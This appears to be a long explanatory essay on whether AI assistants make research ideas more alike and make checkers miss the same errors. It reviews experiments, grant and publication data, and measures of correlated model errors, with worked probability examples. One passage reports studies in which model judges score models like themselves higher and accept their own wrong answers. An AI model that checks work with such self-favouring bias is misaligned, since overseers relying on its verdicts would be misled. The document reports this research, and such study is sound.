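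The simplest measure is the percentage of ideas that are unique. Judges or software group the ideas by concept, and an idea is unique if nobody else's falls in the same group. If eight of the ten students propose alertness, one proposes the booth and one proposes the time of day, two of the ten ideas are unique.

Many studies use embedding distance instead, as Matsui did for solo authors. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a language model represents a text. It can be treated as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so researchers often use 1 minus the cosine as the distance. They then average this distance over all pairs of ideas in a pool, or measure how close each idea is to the average of the others.

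The two measures can rank pools of ideas differently. If five students propose alertness and five propose the booth, no idea is unique. But if the two explanations are 0.8 apart, the average distance is 0.44, because 25 of the 45 possible pairs combine one of each. Ten slightly different theories of alertness could all count as unique with an average distance of only 0.2. The first pool is far more useful to someone looking for the fault in the noise experiment, since half the students in it propose the booth.

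Average distance also doesn't reflect how many ideas there are. If assistants let each student consider twenty explanations instead of two, the students as a group might cover a wider range even if the explanations were more alike on average.

Another difficulty is that embeddings mix what a text proposes with how it is worded. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked people to invent metaphors in English. Some had no AI, some received metaphors from an AI, and some thought of their own metaphor and used the AI only to help explain it. When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors alone, those from people given AI metaphors were more alike than those from people without AI, while those from people who used AI only for the explanation were about as varied as those from people without it. When they included the explanations,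 the responses within each AI group looked more alike than those from people without AI. The AI had apparently given the explanations a common style, which the measure counted as a loss of diversity.

*The shrinking landscape of linguistic diversity in the age of large language models* (Sourati and colleagues, 2026) found that style can converge while content stays much the same. When three models rewrote thousands of texts, variation in the complexity of the writing fell by 21 to 50 percent, but 87 percent of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) proposed a less benign pattern, in which language models make wording more varied but the underlying ideas more alike, and tested it on the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants. If this is right, a measure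 that responds mainly to wording could show more diversity while ideas converge.

Average embedding distance doesn't capture disagreement, which is its worst omission for error correction. An abstract reporting that café noise improves memory and one reporting that it doesn't would probably have similar embeddings, because they share a topic and most of their vocabulary. A field could therefore lose its dissenters without much change in the average distance between its abstracts.

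### Experiments with stories and toys

Much of the research on homogenization goes back to an experiment on fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people each write an eight-sentence story. They randomly assigned people to write unaided or to be able to request either one story idea from GPT-4 or up to five. Readers rated stories by people who could request five ideas 8 percent more novel and 9 percent more useful, meaning suitable for the audience and for publication. But access to AI ideas also made stories more similar to others in their group, by 0.9 points on a 100-point scale for one idea and 0.7 points for five. These increases are larger than they seem because the unaided stories differed by only 8.1 points from the least to the most typical.

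Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer gains by using the AI while readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) disputes the cause, arguing that the stories converged because the ideas all came from the same prompt.

In the best-known example of convergence, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan, with or without ChatGPT. This was one of several creative tasks in experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung, who found that ChatGPT users had better ideas on average. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, reanalysed the data. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, only 6 percent of the ChatGPT users' toy ideas were unique, compared with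 all of the ideas from people working unaided. Nine ChatGPT users independently named their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

The toy task is an extreme case. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that across five experiments, ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because they share data from the same five experiments. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Axios' *Study* (2025) notes that GPT-4 produced more varied ideas than GPT-3.5, though still far less varied than people's.

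Some of the convergence came from the users, who often typed similar prompts. The ten students might do the same, since "Why does noise improve memory?" is the obvious question. Using different assistants might not help much. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. A typical model did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's.

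### The average across experiments

Single experiments tend to become famous because their results are dramatic, so the average is a better guide. An early estimate was large. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, found that AI reduced diversity by 0.86 standard deviations, but they had only six results to combine. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores typically vary.)

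*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, April 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people who used generative AI with people who worked alone. Output produced with AI was more alike, and the effect was small but statistically significant. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a difference of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random idea produced with AI will be more similar to the rest of its group than a random unaided idea is to its own group about 59 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Studies that found no such effect may have gone unpublished, but de Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign that this explains the result.

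The effect was stronger when the task had more constraints. People who suggested improvements to public transport converged more than people who listed unusual uses for a paperclip. Research is closer to the transport task, because an explanation of the noise result has to fit the data, the procedure and what psychologists know about memory. The effect on research may therefore be larger than the average.

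It may also be too high. Few of the participants were researchers, and people who know a field well bring ideas of their own. In Lazar and colleagues' competition, the experts' proposals formed more clusters than the novices' with either search tool. Researchers also care about the outcome and talk to an assistant for longer. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) argues that earlier experiments had too little at stake and too little interaction to predict what happens in real work. In its experiment, people moved away from the AI's first suggestions as they went on and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity.

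De Rooij and Biskjaer also found tentative signs that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using the AI, though only a few of the studies tested for this. If the effect holds up, a student who has worked through her result with an assistant would bring a less independent view to the group meeting, even if she didn't use the assistant there.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users. More experiments of the same kind would therefore not settle whether research ideas become more alike. The combination can matter a lot. In Dong and Yakura's work on metaphors, diversity fell when the AI supplied the idea but barely changed when it only helped to explain one.

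### Grant proposals

Grant proposals describe what researchers want to study, so a pool of them is a good record of a field's ideas. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, analysed proposals and awards from 2021 to 2025 at two American funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used about 5,700 confidential proposals provided by two universities, including rejected ones, and the abstracts of about 131,000 public awards.

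Nobody had recorded which applicants used an assistant, so Qian and colleagues estimated assistant use from the wording of the abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and measured how often each word occurs in the human and rewritten sentences. Suppose a word appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 5 percent of rewritten ones. If it appears in 2 percent of the sentences in later abstracts, a model has probably rewritten about a quarter of those sentences, because three quarters at 1 percent and one quarter at 5 percent average 2 percent. The actual method combines evidence from many words.

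Estimated AI use rose sharply from 2023. Many abstracts showed almost none, while in a second group the estimates clustered around 10 to 15 percent of sentences. The method can only detect AI use in the text of the abstract, so a researcher who took the whole idea from an assistant but wrote the abstract herself would count as a non-user.

Qian and colleagues measured each abstract's distinctiveness by its average embedding distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked the abstracts within each year. Among awards, abstracts with fairly high AI use (the 75th percentile) ranked about 5 percentile points lower at NSF and 4 at NIH than those with fairly low use (the 25th). For an NSF project, that is the difference between being more distinctive than half of its peers and being more distinctive than 45 percent of them. Distinctiveness also fell with AI use among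 the confidential proposals, so the agencies' funding choices don't fully explain the pattern.

Cautious scientists might be more likely to use assistants, which would produce the same pattern even if AI changed no one's ideas. Qian and colleagues therefore compared each investigator's proposals and awards with others by the same person. This controls for lasting differences between people, but not for differences between one person's projects. For example, a scientist might use an assistant for a routine proposal in a busy month and write an ambitious one without it. Qian and colleagues therefore describe their results as correlations.

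They also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the 2021 abstracts, to check whether AI assistance had merely made later abstracts sound alike. The rewriting hardly changed the abstracts' average distinctiveness, which is good evidence that the later fall concerns what researchers proposed to do. It isn't conclusive, because real applicants may also ask an assistant to make a proposal more attractive to reviewers, and the assistant might then emphasise the proposal's conventional parts without changing the planned research.

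The measure compares proposals with last year's awards, not with each other. But proposals that move closer to the whole pool of those awards have usually moved towards its middle, which also makes them more like each other.

Reviewers at NIH may be adding to the effect, since proposals with higher AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded. Those funded projects also produced about 5 percent more papers, with no clear increase in highly cited ones. At NSF, AI use was associated with neither advantage. In Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), Dashun Wang, one of the researchers, raises the possibility of a feedback loop in which AI learns from past successful proposals and future research becomes less adventurous. The data cover too few years to show whether this is happening.

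### Papers that use AI

The 4.63 percent contraction in topics that the University of Chicago reported comes from a much larger study, accepted by *Nature*. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences, and identified 310,957 (0.75 percent) whose research had used AI. They drew batches of papers with and without AI and measured how wide an area each batch covered in an embedding space, which they call knowledge extent. The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers, and the contraction appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of over two hundred subfields.

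Most of the AI in this result is conventional machine learning, although people often cite it as evidence about chatbots. Common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and neural networks that recognise patterns in images. A biologist might train such a network to count cells, which doesn't involve asking it for ideas. Language models appear only in the most recent years. The results for that period point the same way, but Hao and colleagues describe them as preliminary. They also identified AI use from titles and abstracts, so they would have missed most scientists who only discussed a hypothesis with an assistant.

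Hao and colleagues found that AI research concentrated in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's original impact and its priority for funders made almost no difference. The availability of data is therefore the likely cause, and it may not apply to assistants either. Machine learning needs data to learn from, but an assistant can comment on a hypothesis that nobody has collected data on.

The 4.63 percent figure also compares two groups of papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that amount. Papers that share any one tool, such as an electron microscope, would probably cover less ground than other papers in the same science. For science as a whole to narrow, researchers would have to leave other topics to work on the ones that suit AI. The rewards make this plausible, since scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't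 and received nearly five times as many citations.

Hao and colleagues' other well-known finding is that "follow-on engagement" was 22 percent lower for papers that used AI. They measured this by counting how often the later papers that cited a given paper also cited one another. This doesn't measure conversation between colleagues, who may talk every day without citing each other's work.

Sparse citations could still affect error correction. If twenty teams build on the same AI method and one reports a flaw, the other nineteen may not notice. Hao and colleagues also found that the closest pairs of papers that did not cite each other were far more similar than the closest pairs that did, which suggests some teams repeat one another's work without knowing it. They acknowledge that overlapping work can help replication. But when two teams unknowingly run the same experiment, this helps only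 if somebody later compares their results.

### Ideas that models propose by themselves

Other researchers have asked models for research ideas and compared them with what scientists did. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from medicine to sociology, using five language models, each combined with five ways of organising the work. The simplest was a single request. In more elaborate versions, the model criticised its own ideas, or several agents debated or competed. For each idea, the model received five related papers, and in all but the simplest version it could search for more. The instructions called for novelty, in one case for something "unlike anything seen before".

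| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The first row shows a 7.5 percent reduction in variety, which Tang and Yang found in all of the 12 fields except mathematics. Changing the model did little to restore variety. Ideas from two different models were on average 0.570 apart, still less than the distance between two human papers.

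The comparison is somewhat biased against the models. AI ideas are short proposals that follow a template, so their embeddings may be similar for that reason alone, whereas each published paper reflects one team's data, equipment and accidents. In the second and third rows, the human papers were later papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers. A paper can cite another in passing and be about something else, which would make human research look more adventurous than it was. Four of the five models were also fairly small open models. But the fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas, so more capable models do not necessarily produce more varied ones.

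One of Tang and Yang's results matters more for error correction than the average distances do. While 90.4 percent of the AI ideas included a method absent from the starting papers, only 10.5 percent included a new research question. Most human papers probably also apply a new method to an existing question, so the second figure would be more informative with a comparable one for human ideas. Even so, a researcher who relied on such ideas would get many suggestions for improving an experiment but few for reconsidering whether it was the right one, which is how they would find errors in framing.

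Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, studied what kinds of ideas models propose, using 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it, gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those studies, and asked each model for a new idea. The models therefore started from roughly the same reading as the human authors. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the ideas, including its own, into seven categories by the gap they addressed and another seven by the approach they took. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human judges on a sample of 150 papers.

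| Kind of idea | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate literatures, methods or evidence | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method mainly combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

These differences are much larger than those in embedding distance. Chen and colleagues also calculated how evenly the ideas were spread over the seven kinds of gap, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even and 0 means all ideas are of one kind. Human ideas scored 0.93, and the models' ideas scored between 0.55 and 0.76.

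The models' ideas could be good individually. Those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more specific about the problem they addressed than the human ideas, and slightly less generic. The similarity among the models' ideas appears only when someone compares hundreds of them, which no individual user does.

The request probably encouraged this pattern, because it told the models to look for gaps across several papers, which naturally leads to connecting them. Chen and colleagues still found the preference when they tried other wordings, and when they gave two of the models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. When two models reasoned at length before answering, the share of connecting ideas rose from 50 to 71 percent for one and from 52 to 59 percent for the other. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models produced a wider range of hypotheses. Both results can hold because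 the studies measured different things, and hypotheses can cover many subjects while still being formed in the same way.

Human authors had advantages the models lacked, such as lessons from failed experiments, advice from colleagues and years of familiarity with a technique. Their ideas had also survived research and peer review, while the models answered once, without any filtering. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to what a scientist and an assistant would produce together over several weeks.

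A researcher who connects two bodies of work usually accepts both, which makes this recipe less useful for finding mistakes in them. Human ideas were about ten times as likely as AI ideas to replace part of an existing approach (9.1 percent against 0.9 percent) and about eleven times as likely to separate things that earlier work had treated as one (2.3 percent against 0.2 percent). In the noise experiment, somebody has to separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the time of day. An assistant with the habits that Chen and colleagues describe would be more likely to suggest combining the café study with research on attention.

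### How much narrowing, and when it does harm

Research ideas do become more alike with AI use, but the effect is mostly modest when people remain involved. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation in experiments, and 4 or 5 percentile points between lower and higher AI use in grants. It looks larger when models work alone, especially in the kinds of idea they propose.

The best evidence that AI makes ideas more alike comes from the task least like research. Doshi and Hauser randomly assigned access to the AI, so they could show that it made stories more alike, but they studied very short fiction. The grant data concern real science but cannot establish the cause. Studies of AI-generated ideas show what models propose, but not what researchers do with those proposals. For example, the scientists in Bao and colleagues' study preferred suggestions that resembled their own ideas,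 which could preserve variety across a field even if it makes each scientist less adventurous. A field would probably narrow more if researchers acted on an assistant's first suggestion than if they treated it as one option among several.

Less variety can also be worth accepting if the ideas are better. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), AI-generated product ideas were less varied than human ones, but potential customers liked them better on average, and they were seven times as likely to be rated in the top tenth. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of ten unrelated ideas is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three about 0.8. An assistant that reduces ten people's ideas to three distinct ones therefore has to raise average quality by about 0.7 standard deviations for the best idea to be as good as before. That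 seems achievable for products, but it is harder to say for research, because nobody knows which hypotheses are good until someone has tested them.

Convergence does no harm when the shared idea is right. If an assistant told all ten students to alternate silent and noisy sessions throughout the day, their procedures would become more alike, but each experiment would lose a confound. The same goes for ten teams that adopt the correct statistical test. A measure of diversity would fall in both cases, but it would fall just as much if the assistant had persuaded all ten students to rent a soundproof booth, so it can't show whether the shared idea is right.

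These cases differ in whether anyone could have known the right answer in advance. For slips and many faults of method, the answer is in a textbook, so variety mostly means that some people are getting it wrong. There is often no established answer to how a question should be framed or a new result explained. If a field converges on the explanation the assistant usually gives, and that explanation is wrong, nobody may be working on the right one. Timing matters for the same reason. Researchers who agree after a series of experiments are responding to the results, but if they agree beforehand, they may only be repeating what the assistant suggested.

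Researchers could test directly whether convergence has been harmful by giving scientists puzzles that were solved only after a model's training ended, and asking some to propose explanations with the model's help and others without it. They would then compare how varied each group's explanations were and how often they included the right one. If the assisted group's explanations were less varied but included the right one as often, the loss of diversity would matter much less than the embedding distances suggest.

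## Why errors shared by many checkers go uncaught

A shared error is a mistake that several checkers miss because they have the same blind spot. If ten students all rent a soundproof booth on an assistant's advice, someone may still tell one of them that the booth is a problem. This is more likely if the students' critics are good and tend to overlook different things.

### The chance that every checker misses

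If n checkers each miss a given error with probability q, independently of one another, the chance that all of them miss it is qⁿ. Two colleagues who each independently miss 40 percent of errors will both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

Misses can also be correlated. The correlation, r, is 0 if the checkers' misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The simplest model of this assumes a common cause. For a fraction r of errors, the checkers act as one, so they all miss the error with probability q. For the remaining fraction, 1 − r, they work independently and all miss it with probability qⁿ. Adding the two parts gives

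P(all n miss) = rq + (1 − r)qⁿ

Adding checkers reduces only the second part, so the chance that they all miss an error never falls below rq. Similarly, in Bao and colleagues' simulation, a shared bias remains regardless of the number of studies.

Suppose an assistant misses only 20 percent of errors, but repeated consultations have a correlation of 0.8. If the student consults it five times, shared misses let 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent, of errors through, and independent misses add less than a hundredth of one percent. The two colleagues together also miss 16 percent, although each misses 40 percent alone. If she consults the assistant once and asks one independent colleague, both miss only 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent, so asking the colleague helps her more than consulting the assistant four more times.

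### Ten teams and one assistant

The effect is larger for a field. Suppose ten teams all make the mistake of relying on soundproof booths, and the field corrects it as soon as one team notices. If each team asks a different colleague and the colleagues' misses are unrelated, all ten miss the mistake with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about once in 10,000 times. If every team asks the same assistant, all ten miss it about 16 percent of the time.

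Yet each team has improved, because it now misses 20 percent of errors instead of 40. The teams now miss the same errors, however, so nearly every team notices most errors, but some go unnoticed by all of them. No team has a reason to go back to its colleague, since its own work has become more accurate. Dong and Yakura found a similar conflict in their metaphor experiment, where AI ideas raised the ratings of individual metaphors but made the pool less varied.

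The result depends on all ten teams having the same error. A misnamed file, for example, exists in only one lab, so the other nine teams could not have caught it. For mistakes like that, switching from colleagues to the assistant halves the number that go uncaught. The danger is greatest for errors in methods and assumptions that many teams share.

It also depends on the assistant replacing colleagues. If each team consults both the assistant and its own colleague, the chance that every team misses the error falls below 2 in 100,000. But the calculation is optimistic because it assumes that one team noticing the error is enough. That team has to convince the other nine, who may be getting assurances from their assistant that the booth is fine.

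Finally, the example assumes a correlation of 0.8 for the assistant and 0 for the colleagues. Researchers have often measured such correlations for assistants but hardly ever for colleagues.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with an expected 13 percent. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim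 and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A researcher who asks a different company's product for a second opinion may therefore get nearly the same opinion.

These percentages leave out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so they are not values of r. Some wrong answers are tempting enough that unrelated people would choose them too. If the answer key is wrong, the most accurate models will appear to share a mistake.

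Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the most that could remain:

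(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. More capable models still made more similar mistakes. As judges, the models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy.

This favouritism matters if the assistant that helps to write an analysis also checks it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, and each accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

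Other researchers have measured the correlation directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of unrelated judges who would provide the same amount of information:

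effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For nine models, this gives about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models and still found only about two effective votes by this method. Its other measures, which compare the panel with the full range of human answers, gave between 2.3 and 6.5.

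Newer models are more accurate, but their errors don't seem to be more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones was only 0.07. Combining the two groups roughly doubled the effective number of independent votes compared with leading models alone. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models, so the extra independence did not make up for the weaker members' lower accuracy.

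Voting may be the wrong way to use several checkers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. But for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. A research team needs only one checker to flag a problem, provided someone on the team can recognise a good objection when most of the checkers raise none.

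Models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compared it to a river. Across 100 open-ended requests, the average embedding similarity between two models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers and compared these scores only with scores for answers to unrelated requests. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 even when the answers contained different ideas. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so this explains only part of the similarity. But neither paper measures errors, and assistants that give similar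 answers to open-ended requests might still find different faults in a paper.

### From test questions to drafts

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a colleague's work, finding errors in research papers. The researchers planted errors in recent papers and recorded which ones each AI reviewer found. For 177 errors in astrophysics papers, the correlation between the errors found by two reviewers ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, depending on the pair. One of the best reviewers retrieves and reads the cited papers, and another is a programming agent that writes its own checks. The correlation between these two was 0.27 overall and about 0.04 for errors in citations and in numbers, although both relied at least partly on the same Claude model. How a system checks a paper may therefore matter as much as which model it runs on. However, two of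 the six reviewers combined the findings of three models, so the range is not limited to pairs of single assistants.

The ten teams in the example use the same assistant, which should produce a higher correlation. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by one model together found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another developer found 56.7 percent. When at least one of two same-model reviews found an error, both found it about half the time, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. The other developer's model may simply have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by that model alone. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the raw output.

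In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Combining thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7 percent. If the answers had not shared an error, combining them would have reduced it by at least 74 percent. When copies of a model debated for three rounds, the spread of their answers shrank by 93 percent, but their shared error did not change. A student who asks an assistant the same question again and gets the same answer therefore learns very little about whether it is right.

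Most of those models were small, and getting a number wrong is different from overlooking a fault. Together, the measurements suggest that 0.8 is possible when teams ask one assistant the same question in the same words, but probably too high when ten teams send the assistant different drafts.

### Checking the formula against real errors

The common-cause formula can also exaggerate the danger, because it assumes that errors are either shared by all checkers or unrelated. In Kohli's data, the nine models were wrong 32 percent of the time on average, and all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, fewer than one such item would be expected. With a correlation of 0.39, the common-cause formula predicts about 127.

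A model in which errors vary gradually in how hard they are to catch comes closer. Each error has its own probability of being missed, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) that matches the average error rate and the correlation. Under this model, all nine would be wrong on about 47 items.

Two groups of checkers with the same average correlation between their errors can differ in how often they all fail. Hossain and colleagues note that when a panel of judges votes, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable, if a few judges share a weakness that the others lack.

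### Colleagues have blind spots too

Assuming that colleagues miss errors independently overstates how well they catch them as a group. Ten psychologists who learned from the same textbooks may all think of silence as neutral, just as many doctors once accepted that acid caused ulcers.

Kohli estimated how independent people are by drawing random groups of ten from the answers 100 people gave to each item. The groups were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. On the same three sets of items, the models' correlations were between 0.33 and 0.39. But Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of the 100 people chose, so a mistake that most of them shared counted as correct, which makes people look more independent than they are. The people were also labelling sentences, and colleagues who trained in the same field probably share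 more blind spots than these labellers do.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared three experts with four models on the same questions about each of 24 papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer. The models' answers overlapped more with one another than the experts' did. On questions about methods, the experts tended to raise different points, while the models tended to leave out the same ones, such as whether the sample was large enough. However, a model's answer overlapped with an expert's about as much as two experts' answers did. Consulting one assistant therefore seems to add about as different a view as consulting another expert, and consulting a second assistant seems to add less. One of the four models scored the overlap, and the scores measured what the answers mentioned, which is only indirect evidence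 of what they missed.

None of these studies measured how often colleagues in the same field overlook the same fault in a paper. The table shows how much the chance that all ten teams miss an error depends on that unknown frequency, under the common-cause model and under the model with gradual differences in difficulty.

| Whom each team asks | Errors missed by each | Correlation | All ten miss: common cause | All ten miss: gradual difficulty |
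|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 40% | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| A colleague | 40% | 0.1 | 4% | 0.4% |
| A colleague | 40% | 0.2 | 8% | 1.6% |
| The same assistant | 20% | 0.4 | 8% | 1.8% |
| The same assistant | 20% | 0.8 | 16% | 12% |

If the correlation between misses is 0.2 for colleagues and 0.4 for the assistant, every team gains by switching to the assistant, and the field loses almost nothing. If colleagues' misses are independent, the same switch makes the field more than a hundred times as likely to overlook an error.

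How often colleagues miss the same error probably depends on the kind of error. One reviewer may miss a faulty statistical test that the next one catches, but all of them can miss an assumption they learned as students. A second colleague from the same field adds little when checking such assumptions, while an assistant that has learned from the literature of other fields might add more.

### How a field keeps a minority view alive

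These calculations assume that checking happens only once. Over time, a field can recover from a shared error if somebody keeps working on the alternative.

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated how the correction of a shared error can depend on who hears from whom. In the model, scientists choose between an established method and a new one that is slightly better, though nobody knows this yet. Each uses the method that currently looks better to them, then updates their beliefs from their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Only scientists who try the new method produce evidence about it. If it does badly at first and everyone hears, they may all abandon it, and then no new evidence will correct them. If each scientist hears from only a few others, some will miss the bad news and keep using the new method long enough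 for its advantage to show. Sparsely connected communities are therefore slower but more often right, a result now known as the Zollman effect.

Paul Smaldino and colleagues (2024) generalise this in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*. Transient diversity means that members of a group pursue different solutions for a while before they agree on one. Sparse communication can produce it, and so can people's reluctance to change their habits. They argue that many ways of improving group decisions work by increasing transient diversity, although this takes more time and may not help with simple problems.

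Diversity of views does have to end eventually, but scientists who seldom hear from one another and start with very firm beliefs may never agree, whatever the evidence. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that delaying agreement can do harm when a successful theory is already available. In medicine, for example, patients may go without a treatment that works while researchers pursue alternatives.

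*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) questions how often the Zollman effect occurs. The effect requires few scientists, closely matched methods and experiments that each yield little data. Under most other conditions, well-connected communities are about as reliable as sparse ones, and faster. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that telling scientists to communicate less is poor advice.

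This is a strong argument against isolating researchers from one another, but a weaker one for giving them a shared assistant. In Zollman's model, connections between scientists usually help because they bring new data. An assistant that gives ten teams the same advice adds no data. If it steers all ten away from the less popular method, that method loses its supporters as quickly as it would in a fully connected community, but the teams don't get the extra evidence that such a community would have shared.

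An assistant could also have the opposite effect. It might tell the student about an old experiment on booths that nobody in her department remembers, and so revive an idea that the field had dropped. Network models can't show which effect is more common, because that depends on what assistants recommend when most of the literature supports one side.

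## How well assistants and human reviewers find errors

In the examples with ten teams, a colleague missed 40 percent of errors and an assistant missed 20 percent, but those figures were illustrative. To measure actual rates, researchers need papers whose errors they already know, so they usually insert errors themselves. A reviewer's detection rate is the share of these known errors that the reviewer reports.

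### What human reviewers catch

In a 1998 trial, Godlee and colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for a general medical journal. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this average.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a similar test on 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30 percent. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper helped only slightly.

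Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, in which the method of assigning patients to treatments favours one group. Over 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted it, compared with under 40 percent of those who did not reject one. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

The counts may be somewhat too low. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from another *BMJ* experiment recalls listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted. Stopping there is sensible when a paper is beyond repair, but the experiment would have recorded the remaining errors as missed. Stopping early can't explain the results of reviewers who were willing to let a paper through, because they found fewer errors than those who rejected it.

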